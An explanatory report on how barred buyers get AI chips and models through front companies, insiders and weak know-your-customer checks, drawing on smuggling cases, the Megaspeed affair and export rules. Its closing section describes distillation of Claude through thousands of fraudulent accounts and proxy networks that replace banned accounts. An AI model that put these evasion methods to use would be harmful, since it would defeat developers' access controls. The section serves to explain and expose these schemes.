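# Front companies, bribed or coerced insiders, and know-your-customer rules in the control of access to AI

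## What is controlled, and who guards it

The United States restricts who may obtain advanced AI chips, and AI companies restrict who may use their models. Some of the governments and firms shut out by these restrictions have obtained the chips or models anyway, by concealing themselves behind another buyer or getting help from insiders. In October 2025, for instance, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that prosecutors described falsified shipping papers, hidden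 recipients and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

Court filings allege that some of the participants bought their chips from suppliers in the United States. A supplier that knew where the chips were going could have refused to sell them. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the product for, before and during the sale. The effectiveness of these checks depends on what the barred party wants and who can refuse to provide it.

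Most of the legal restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls. BIS has widened its controls on AI chips since October 2022, with some reversals, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These controls mainly target companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the regulations' name for countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

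### Five things a barred party may want

Chips give their holder the most freedom. Someone with a few thousand chips and the electricity to run them can train a new model or run an existing one without anyone outside the building knowing. Rented computing power can be used for the same work, but the data centre operator keeps the machines, sees at least the customer's account and bill, and can cut the customer off.

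Model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has the chips to run it can use the model without the developer's monitoring or account bans. Customers of a closed model use it through the developer's or a cloud company's servers and never receive the weights. This gives them much less than a copy of the weights would, but a customer who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

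Know-how is what engineers know or have written down, such as how to lay out a chip, or which training methods work and which waste a month. Of the things controlled, it takes the longest to put to use, and nobody can take it back once someone else has learned it.

| What is wanted | What it allows | Who decides on access | What forbids it, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Training and running any model, unobserved | The chip seller, and a BIS licensing officer where the sale needs a licence | Law |
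| Rented computing power | The same work, for as long as the rental lasts | The data-centre operator, and a BIS licensing officer for large volumes | Law, for large volumes at data centres outside the United States; otherwise contract |
| Model weights | Running and altering the model without its developer | The AI developer | Contract and trade-secret law; no export classification of their own |
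| Use of a closed model | Answers on request, and raw material for distillation | The AI developer or a cloud company | Mostly contract |
| Know-how | Building one's own version | The employer or university | Law, for controlled technology; otherwise contract and trade-secret law |

The five can partly replace one another. A firm that cannot buy chips may rent them, and a firm that can do neither on the scale it wants may try to learn from someone else's model. So a stricter check on one will probably shift some demand to another.

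Breaking the law carries much heavier penalties than breaking a contract. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, while a company that breaks an AI developer's terms of service risks a closed account and perhaps a lawsuit. The gatekeepers' legal duties also differ. A chip exporter who skips the checks may be breaking the law, whereas a developer whose terms exclude certain customers usually has only its own policy to enforce.

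### How US export control works

An export licence is permission from BIS to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a particular use. The rules also apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a single foreign country, so one Malaysian company may need permission from BIS to hand a server to another Malaysian company.

Licensing officers judge each application under the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, the officer refuses the application unless the applicant can show why it should be approved. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for shipments from the United States to China or Macau that meet certain conditions. The class is defined by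 a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000 and a second limit on memory bandwidth. TPP is the measure of computing power in US export rules, based on a chip's operations per second and the length of the numbers it handles. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies operating in third countries, so an application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai can get a more lenient review than one to send them to the same company's subsidiary in Jakarta.

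That subsidiary needs a licence in the first place because the chip rules follow the company as well as the place. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. The later history of the rules left some doubt about whether it had survived, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it had, as the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A seller therefore has to find out who owns the buyer, all the way up to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. An address in Singapore settles nothing. (It also creates the motive for a front company, which deals in its own name for a hidden party that could not lawfully or openly make the deal.)

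In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item from its declared buyer or destination to a barred one. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the seller meets reporting requirements.

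BIS can also put foreign companies, institutions and people on the Entity List, which bars sellers from sending them specified US-controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. In late November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The entries cover every item subject to the export regulations, and licence applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had taken place.

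A listing is a judgement about risk and needs much less proof than a conviction. Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" in Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Singapore's government had been investigating the company since February 2025, including over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, but the authorities found insufficient evidence that its former chief executive had committed a crime. The list is also limited because it consists of names. BIS entered "7Road International" as an alias for two of the Megaspeed companies, which helps sellers recognise that alias but not a newly registered company.

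Some licence requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, such as how a customer will use the chips. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the fact is true, and an enforcer may infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the evidence. This removes most of the legal advantage of not asking. A distributor who suspects that a customer is buying for somebody else and deliberately avoids finding out may "know" it in law, but one deceived by a good forgery probably does not.

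BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a specific exporter an "is informed" letter, which says that particular products now need a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer describes these letters as an informal tool. Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025, about exports to China. The letters are quick because BIS does not have to publish a general rule first, but a competitor that has not received a letter may go on selling much the same thing.

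A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If a chip designer in California shows a controlled design file to a colleague who is a Chinese national, their employer may need a licence. This rule makes employers and universities gatekeepers of know-how, but it covers only controlled technology. Much of what an AI researcher knows about training a model falls outside it, so the employer has to protect that knowledge through confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law.

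### Where export control gives out

Model weights had an export classification for less than two years, and it never had practical force. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best downloadable ones, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission removed the classification for model weights, number 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster.

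As of December 2026, the control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights, so an official who wants to stop a developer from sending its weights abroad has to find another legal basis. The export regulations have a residual category for items that no specific entry covers, and unpublished weights probably fall there. Most sales in that category need no licence, but a sale to a company on the Entity List can. Copying a company's weights without permission can still be theft of a trade secret.

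Export controls have mostly not covered the use of closed models. For years BIS held that a company was not exporting software if it kept the software on a US server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sets out this history. BIS's opinions concerned ordinary commercial software, but they fit closed models well, because the customer receives only answers and the weights stay on the server. So it is the developer's terms of service that keep a barred firm out. The government can still restrict access itself, as it did for eighteen days in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

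BIS had reasoned in the same way about rented computing power, concluding in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations and reaffirming this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy certain chips could therefore still rent time on them in a third country. The November 2026 rule narrowed that gap by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply such companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

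### Deceiving, corrupting and pressuring a gatekeeper

A barred party that wants any of the five things needs somebody to let it through, and it can get that help in three ways. It can deceive the gatekeeper about who is asking or what the access is for. It can bribe the gatekeeper, or an employee with the right access, who then helps knowingly in return for money or some other gain. Or it can coerce such a person, who then helps knowingly out of fear, either because someone has threatened them or their family or because a government with a hold over them can compel them to help.

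A know-your-customer check is meant to counter deception. It gives facts to a gatekeeper who intends to act on them and would decide wrongly without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the phrase in this sense in a supplement to its regulations titled "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags. A red flag is a warning sign in a transaction. The bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a twenty-eighth red flag, which is renting out computing power to help train a model with controlled weights for a company that is headquartered in certain destinations or whose ultimate parent is. A seller who sees a red flag and doesn't ask about it comes closer to having "knowledge" in the legal sense.

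Know-your-customer checks help a seller find out who is buying, but a sales manager who has been bribed or threatened into approving a front company already knows what it is. The checks may still help a little, because the manager has to leave false paperwork that a colleague or an auditor might later read. They do nothing to stop an engineer who copies model weights for a foreign government, since there is no sale to check. To prevent that, the employer has to depend on vetting its staff and limiting what any one of them can reach.

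Real cases do not always fit one kind. A planted employee deceives the employer to get hired and then works as an insider. A seller can also be part of the scheme, as US prosecutors alleged in November 2025 when they charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, one of the accused had founded Bitworks, an Alabama distributor that acquired the restricted hardware legally and then sold it to Janford Realtor, a Florida company that another of the accused controlled. If the allegation is right, the person responsible for checking the customer at that sale was part of the scheme. That left the checking to the firms that supplied Bitworks, which would have had to ask about Bitworks's customers to stop the chips.

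## Front companies that buy AI chips

A front company buys goods for a hidden party that an honest seller would have turned away. The company signs the contract and pays the invoice, but the hidden party decides what it buys and ends up with the goods. An agent who buys openly for a client isn't a front, because the seller knows about the client. A company that buys chips for its own use and later sells them for its own profit to a customer an honest seller would have refused isn't a front either, though it may well be breaking the law.

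The term "front company" describes a company's role in a particular deal. A distributor may serve fifty honest customers and act as a front for one more. But sellers often check what type of company a buyer is, and several types look like fronts from the outside.

| Type of company | What it is | Does it buy for a hidden party? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | A company dealing in its own name for a party that could not lawfully or openly make the deal | Yes, by definition | The company may be; the deal often isn't |
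| Shell company | A registered company with no real business | Sometimes | Yes, in itself |
| Shelf company | A company that somebody registered, left idle for years and then sold, so that the new owner gets an old registration date | Sometimes | Yes, in itself |
| Reseller | A company that buys goods to sell them on | Only if it conceals a customer its supplier would refuse | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a barred parent | A separate company that a barred firm owns | Not if it buys for itself and its ownership is open | Yes, but what it may buy depends on the rule |

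A seller that screens only for shells will block many harmless companies and miss a front with staff and a warehouse. A shelf company can get past a seller that treats long-established customers as safer. Resellers are the hardest to deal with because much of the trade depends on them. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, and finally to its end user. Resellers also have an innocent reason to withhold their customers' names, since a supplier that knew them could sell to those customers directly.

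### Small buyers inside the United States

Janford Realtor, the Florida company that bought chips from the Alabama distributor Bitworks, is close to a typical front company. According to the Department of Justice, two of the four people charged in November 2025 owned and controlled it, and it never took part in a real estate transaction despite its name. BIS advises exporters to be suspicious when a product does not fit the buyer's line of business, such as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. An estate agent ordering data-centre chips is a similar mismatch.

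Prosecutors allege four exports. The first two took 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 separate H200 chips, as Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports. Investigators say the defendants falsified documents, drew up fake contracts and misled the authorities about where the goods were going. If prosecutors are right that the founder of Bitworks knowingly took part, the false papers would have served to deceive customs officers and any supplier further up the chain that asked Bitworks about its customers, rather than Bitworks itself.

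Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that led to Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea, involved far more money. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen who ran an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Prosecutors allege that both men conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of an AI company in China. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

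Prosecutors allege that Gong's group obtained chips through straw purchasers, who told suppliers that the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring* lists shell companies and fake labels among the methods. The labels served to deceive anyone who looked at the boxes after the sale, but buying the chips required deceiving suppliers only about the customer.

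The scheme worked largely because the buyer had an American address. A sale from one US company to another isn't an export, so a supplier that believed the buyer's story had no licence to apply for, and no licensing officer saw the transaction. A supplier that checked a company register would have found a real American company. To find the problem, it would have had to ask where the buyer meant to install so many chips and who was really paying for them. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million from China, which would have shown who was paying, but a supplier paid by a Texas company may never have seen where the money came from.

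The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, on the same day that the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, according to The Wire China. The new policy did not make the earlier sales lawful, and exporters still need a licence. But it shows how quickly the rules on who may buy chips can change, and a front company set up to evade them may soon have no purpose.

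### Orders in the names of Thai companies

A manufacturer's check did work in another case. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* identifies the intended supplier only as a computer hardware company in California.

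According to The Daily Signal's summary of the criminal complaint, the three men allegedly began working together in May 2023 and named Thai companies as the purchasers. They tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order collapsed because the company that made the chips was unable to confirm that a genuine Thai customer would be using them. In April 2024 English ordered 500 servers through a second Thai company and again certified the end user. That order also failed, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed*.

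An end-user certificate is the buyer's own statement. Prosecutors can use it later, but a dishonest buyer can easily sign a false one. The manufacturer in this case seems to have looked for evidence independent of the people placing the order and found none. The complaint quotes text messages in which the defendants discussed "fake" corporate niceties that would help the purchases go through. These can satisfy a seller who only wants complete paperwork, but not one who checks whether a Thai company actually needs 600 restricted servers.

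Still, the first refusal did not end the attempt. English allegedly came back with a different company name, and the FBI did not arrest Zheng until March 2026, almost two years after the second order. A refused buyer can also go to a less careful seller. (Court cases are a poor guide to how often that happens, because a buyer who gives up after one refusal, or who succeeds and never gets caught, leaves no case to read.)

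Prosecutors in Singapore have centred their case on the claim that the buyer lied to the seller. In November 2026 they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a company director, for consenting to fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that there were 917 servers and that Shi was the fifth person charged. To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show what the buyer told the supplier and that it was false, but they do not have to prove a breach of American export law, which a Singapore court has no duty to enforce. This gives suppliers a reason to get a buyer's promises in writing, even if they doubt them.

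### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is much harder to classify than Janford. It had data centres and real customers. Crypto News Navigator reported that one of them was the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Until the November 2026 rule, a company outside China could generally rent chips to Chinese customers lawfully. A company that did only this would not be a front for buying chips, because the chips would stay where the seller thought they were.

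Megaspeed grew out of a Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm. 7Road spun off the subsidiary in 2023, within months of the first American chip controls. Thairath reports that the buyer was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. Tom's Hardware describes 7Road as backed by state investors, while a letter published by Senator Cotton's office calls it government-owned.

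Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia chips, around 136,000 of them, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to the Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath cites. More than half were from the Blackwell series, Nvidia's newest at the time, which the United States did not allow into China. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that in June 2024 the company was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology over the following year. The senator's letter estimates that Megaspeed's purchases came to nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year, and describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore.

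Nvidia checked at least two things. One was ownership. Its spokesperson said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. That may well have been correct as a reading of the share register, but a clean register was also the natural result of 7Road's sale of its subsidiary. It shows who holds the shares. It doesn't show on whose behalf the company places an order, or who put up the money, and a front's hidden party has every reason not to be a shareholder. (Banks have tried for decades to look behind registers to the beneficial owner, the natural person who in the end owns or controls a company, and a later section takes up their record.)

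Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centres and said it found no diversion. But Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count with customs records and found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw, according to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The gap is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit between sites, or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Inspecting a building can only confirm that the machines in it are there.

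The New York Times reported that American officials had earlier found Nvidia chips ordered by Megaspeed, still in their boxes, at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia. The chips may have been waiting for a new data centre to be ready, or someone may have meant to send them on. The officials could not tell which from one visit, but a second visit some months later, with a list of serial numbers, might have settled it.

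The official chronology suggests that the US government and Megaspeed's suppliers acted on their doubts about the company at different times. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. Super Micro, an American server maker, says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, about four months after Super Micro's block. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police made an in-person check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

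Accounts differ on why the case then took so long. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The two departments published their statement a week later, and said it was partly meant to correct inaccurate reporting. They said the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check, but did not address the lawyer's role.

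The strongest allegation so far is in a federal indictment in Manhattan from 8 December 2026. It accuses Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company, of financing the purchase of Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating their shipment to China. The indictment describes Shao's company as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Two of Shao's alleged co-conspirators had worked at Super Micro, so the case is partly about insiders. Shao is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it has systems for complying with US export rules.

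If the indictment's allegations are true, Megaspeed was a front in those deals, whatever its role in its dealings with Alibaba. Its real business would also have made it a better front than Janford, because a cloud company has an obvious use for thousands of chips. A large order raises no suspicion, and a visiting inspector finds running machines.

Physical evidence may also be emerging in China. In late November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it was looking into reports that one of its Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks had turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026). A rack is easier to trace than loose chips because the manufacturer should know who first bought it.

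Megaspeed attracted wide public attention for another reason. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). US officials have accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Nobody has publicly shown that the relationship affected what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed or how carefully it checked. The departments' joint statement mentions Alice Huang only as the chief executive whom the agents interviewed.

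### Aivres and the 50 per cent rule

Tom's Hardware traces Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware to Aivres Systems, a California server company owned by the Chinese manufacturer Inspur. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023. According to the OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, Inspur then gave its American subsidiary the name Aivres, and the subsidiary kept acquiring Nvidia chips and exporting servers through Southeast Asia.

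Aivres was not obviously a front when it bought from Nvidia. It had changed its name after its parent was blacklisted, which looks like concealment, but anyone who looked could learn who owned it. It could buy because the Entity List covers companies by name, and a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent. BIS warned sellers that an unlisted subsidiary might pass goods to its listed parent, but the parent's listing did not by itself bar sales to the subsidiary. In March 2025, BIS added six more subsidiaries of the Inspur group to the list by name, but not Aivres. Aivres is also in California, so a sale to it from another American company did not cross a border.

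It is harder to establish what Aivres knew about where its exported servers were going. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* reports an allegation that $5.6 billion worth of advanced American AI technology reached Inspur between April 2024 and February 2026, some of it through Aivres and Southeast Asia. If Aivres knowingly supplied Inspur, its parent company, through buyers in third countries, those buyers were the fronts, and Aivres was a seller that did not want to identify them as such. The OECD entry mentions federal investigations. The arrangement may not be unusual. A CBS News investigation found other Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

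In September 2025 BIS tried to close the gap between parents and subsidiaries with a rule known as the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any entity in which they owned 50 per cent or more. Thompson Hine (2025) explains that BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury's rule for economic sanctions and that it adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a chip buyer and another owned 20 per cent, the rule would cover the buyer even though neither owner controlled it. A buyer in which listed companies owned 49 per cent would not be restricted automatically, but BIS told sellers to treat a substantial minority stake as a red flag. A seller who knew that a buyer had a listed owner also had to find out the size of the stake.

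The affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension applied to companies from every country. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned exporters that the rule would return automatically in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, sellers of AI chips must still follow the separate licence rule based on where a foreign buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can still buy most other goods freely.

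It is unclear whether the Affiliates Rule would have done much about the cases here. Egan and colleagues describe it as covering certain foreign entities, so it would not have stopped Aivres from buying inside the United States. Megaspeed had no listed parent on its register. The rule is aimed at subsidiaries whose ownership anyone can trace, which are the companies least like fronts. Its main effect on fronts might be to create more of them, since a listed company that can no longer buy through its own subsidiary has a stronger reason to buy through somebody else's. This is not an argument against the rule, because a front costs more to run than a subsidiary and its owners can be prosecuted. But officials who expected the purchases to end would probably be disappointed.

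### Sophgo and the chips made at TSMC

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, reportedly obtained AI chips without anyone having to smuggle a finished product. Huawei designs its own Ascend AI chips but has trouble getting them made. Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, from producing them for Huawei. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made.

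TSMC found that a chip ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, matched the one in Huawei's product. It told the US government and soon stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 US restrictions took effect. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. No court has established how the design got from one company to the other, so Sophgo's role as a front remains an allegation, though the matching chips are hard to explain otherwise.

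Sophgo was a genuine chip designer and was not on the US Entity List at the time. If the allegation is right, TSMC was falsely told that the chip was Sophgo's own design, and a check of Sophgo's identity would not have exposed this. But TSMC also had the design, which it needed to make the chip. A foundry can see roughly how large a chip is and how many transistors it contains, and a big AI processor looks different from the modest chips that most small designers order. A procedure that covers only the customer's identity would miss this evidence, which was the best available.

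Under BIS's January 2025 rule, foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome this presumption if, for instance, BIS has approved the designer, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and comes from a packaging company that BIS trusts. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption for designers without approval, according to Morrison Foerster. The presumption shifts the burden from spotting a suspicious customer to proving that the chip is harmless, and a well-made front company finds that proof much harder to fake.

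Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei through intermediaries. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two. Even allowing for that and for each die's weaker performance, this one alleged front may have brought China more AI chips than all the smuggling of Nvidia products in 2024.

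### How many chips have got through

All totals for smuggled chips are estimates, because nobody counts the chips at the border. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press investigations and other indirect evidence, which is thin. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export controls that spring.

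Criminal cases offer a rough test of these figures. According to the joint statement, by mid-November 2026 the United States had charged seventeen people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, and the allegations involved billions of dollars. The Super Micro case alone concerns servers worth more than $2.5 billion. At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 a chip, that sum would buy roughly 74,000 chips, though the true number is probably lower because the servers' value includes other components. Ten thousand chips would cost $340 million at the same price, so if the Super Micro allegations hold up and a fair share of those sales took place in 2024, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range is too low.

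However, adding these cases together could count the same server three times. Prosecutors say that some of the Super Micro servers went through Megaspeed, and Megaspeed bought through Aivres, whose exports make up part of the $5.6 billion allegation against Inspur. An import into Malaysia is also not in itself a diversion, and most of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips may have stayed where the company said they were. The estimates for 2024 therefore still seem the best available, and the middle of the range seems more believable than either end. Demand has not limited diversion. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price.

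In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out how large and heavy the company's newest systems were. According to the indictment, however, Janford's 400 chips were already in China by then, and five months later Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling. A system's size and weight offer little protection when a company with a warehouse and a freight forwarder can order it openly and send it on. Nvidia's statement in December 2025 concerned only Megaspeed, but the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier may refuse a customer on suspicion without having found any diversion, but the public statement was more reassuring than Nvidia's own decision supported.

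On 3 December 2026, senators of both parties on the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang about what he knew of possible diversion (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Shao was indicted five days later. The indictment does not show that Huang's testimony was false, because prosecutors can have messages and bank records that a supplier has never seen. By then the Justice Department had served Nvidia with subpoenas connected to Megaspeed, though a source told McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt that Nvidia was not the target (*DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company*, 2026). Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. In the week of the hearing, it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly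 report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations.

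## False accounts and resellers as routes to closed models

A front company that buys chips has to get a large order past a seller, but a barred company that wants to use a closed model can spread its demand over thousands of small accounts in different names. An inspector can look for a server by its serial number, whereas a model's answers are text that the company can copy for free. The developer can cut off access at any moment, but the company keeps the answers it has already received.

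Developers, rather than the law, usually decide who is barred. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Other developers have different rules. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had confirmed serving the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to yam News' *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). OpenAI said it forbids direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services from permitted countries. So Alibaba could openly use OpenAI's services while, if Anthropic is right, people linked to Alibaba were reaching Claude through false accounts.

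A barred company can pay a proxy service instead of opening accounts itself. These services are resellers that pass requests to a closed model through accounts they control, which hides who sent the requests.

### What Anthropic found in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by attempting a task and receiving a score.

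MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, about four fifths of the total, and concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had just over 150,000, less than 1 per cent. Its requests involved reasoning, grading and harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks the rewordings were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

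Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that saw the same activity. The evidence it describes varies in strength across the three. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with a company gathering training data, but a reseller's ordinary customers might also switch quickly to a new model.

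Anthropic also found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network could replace it.

### Why each account looks ordinary

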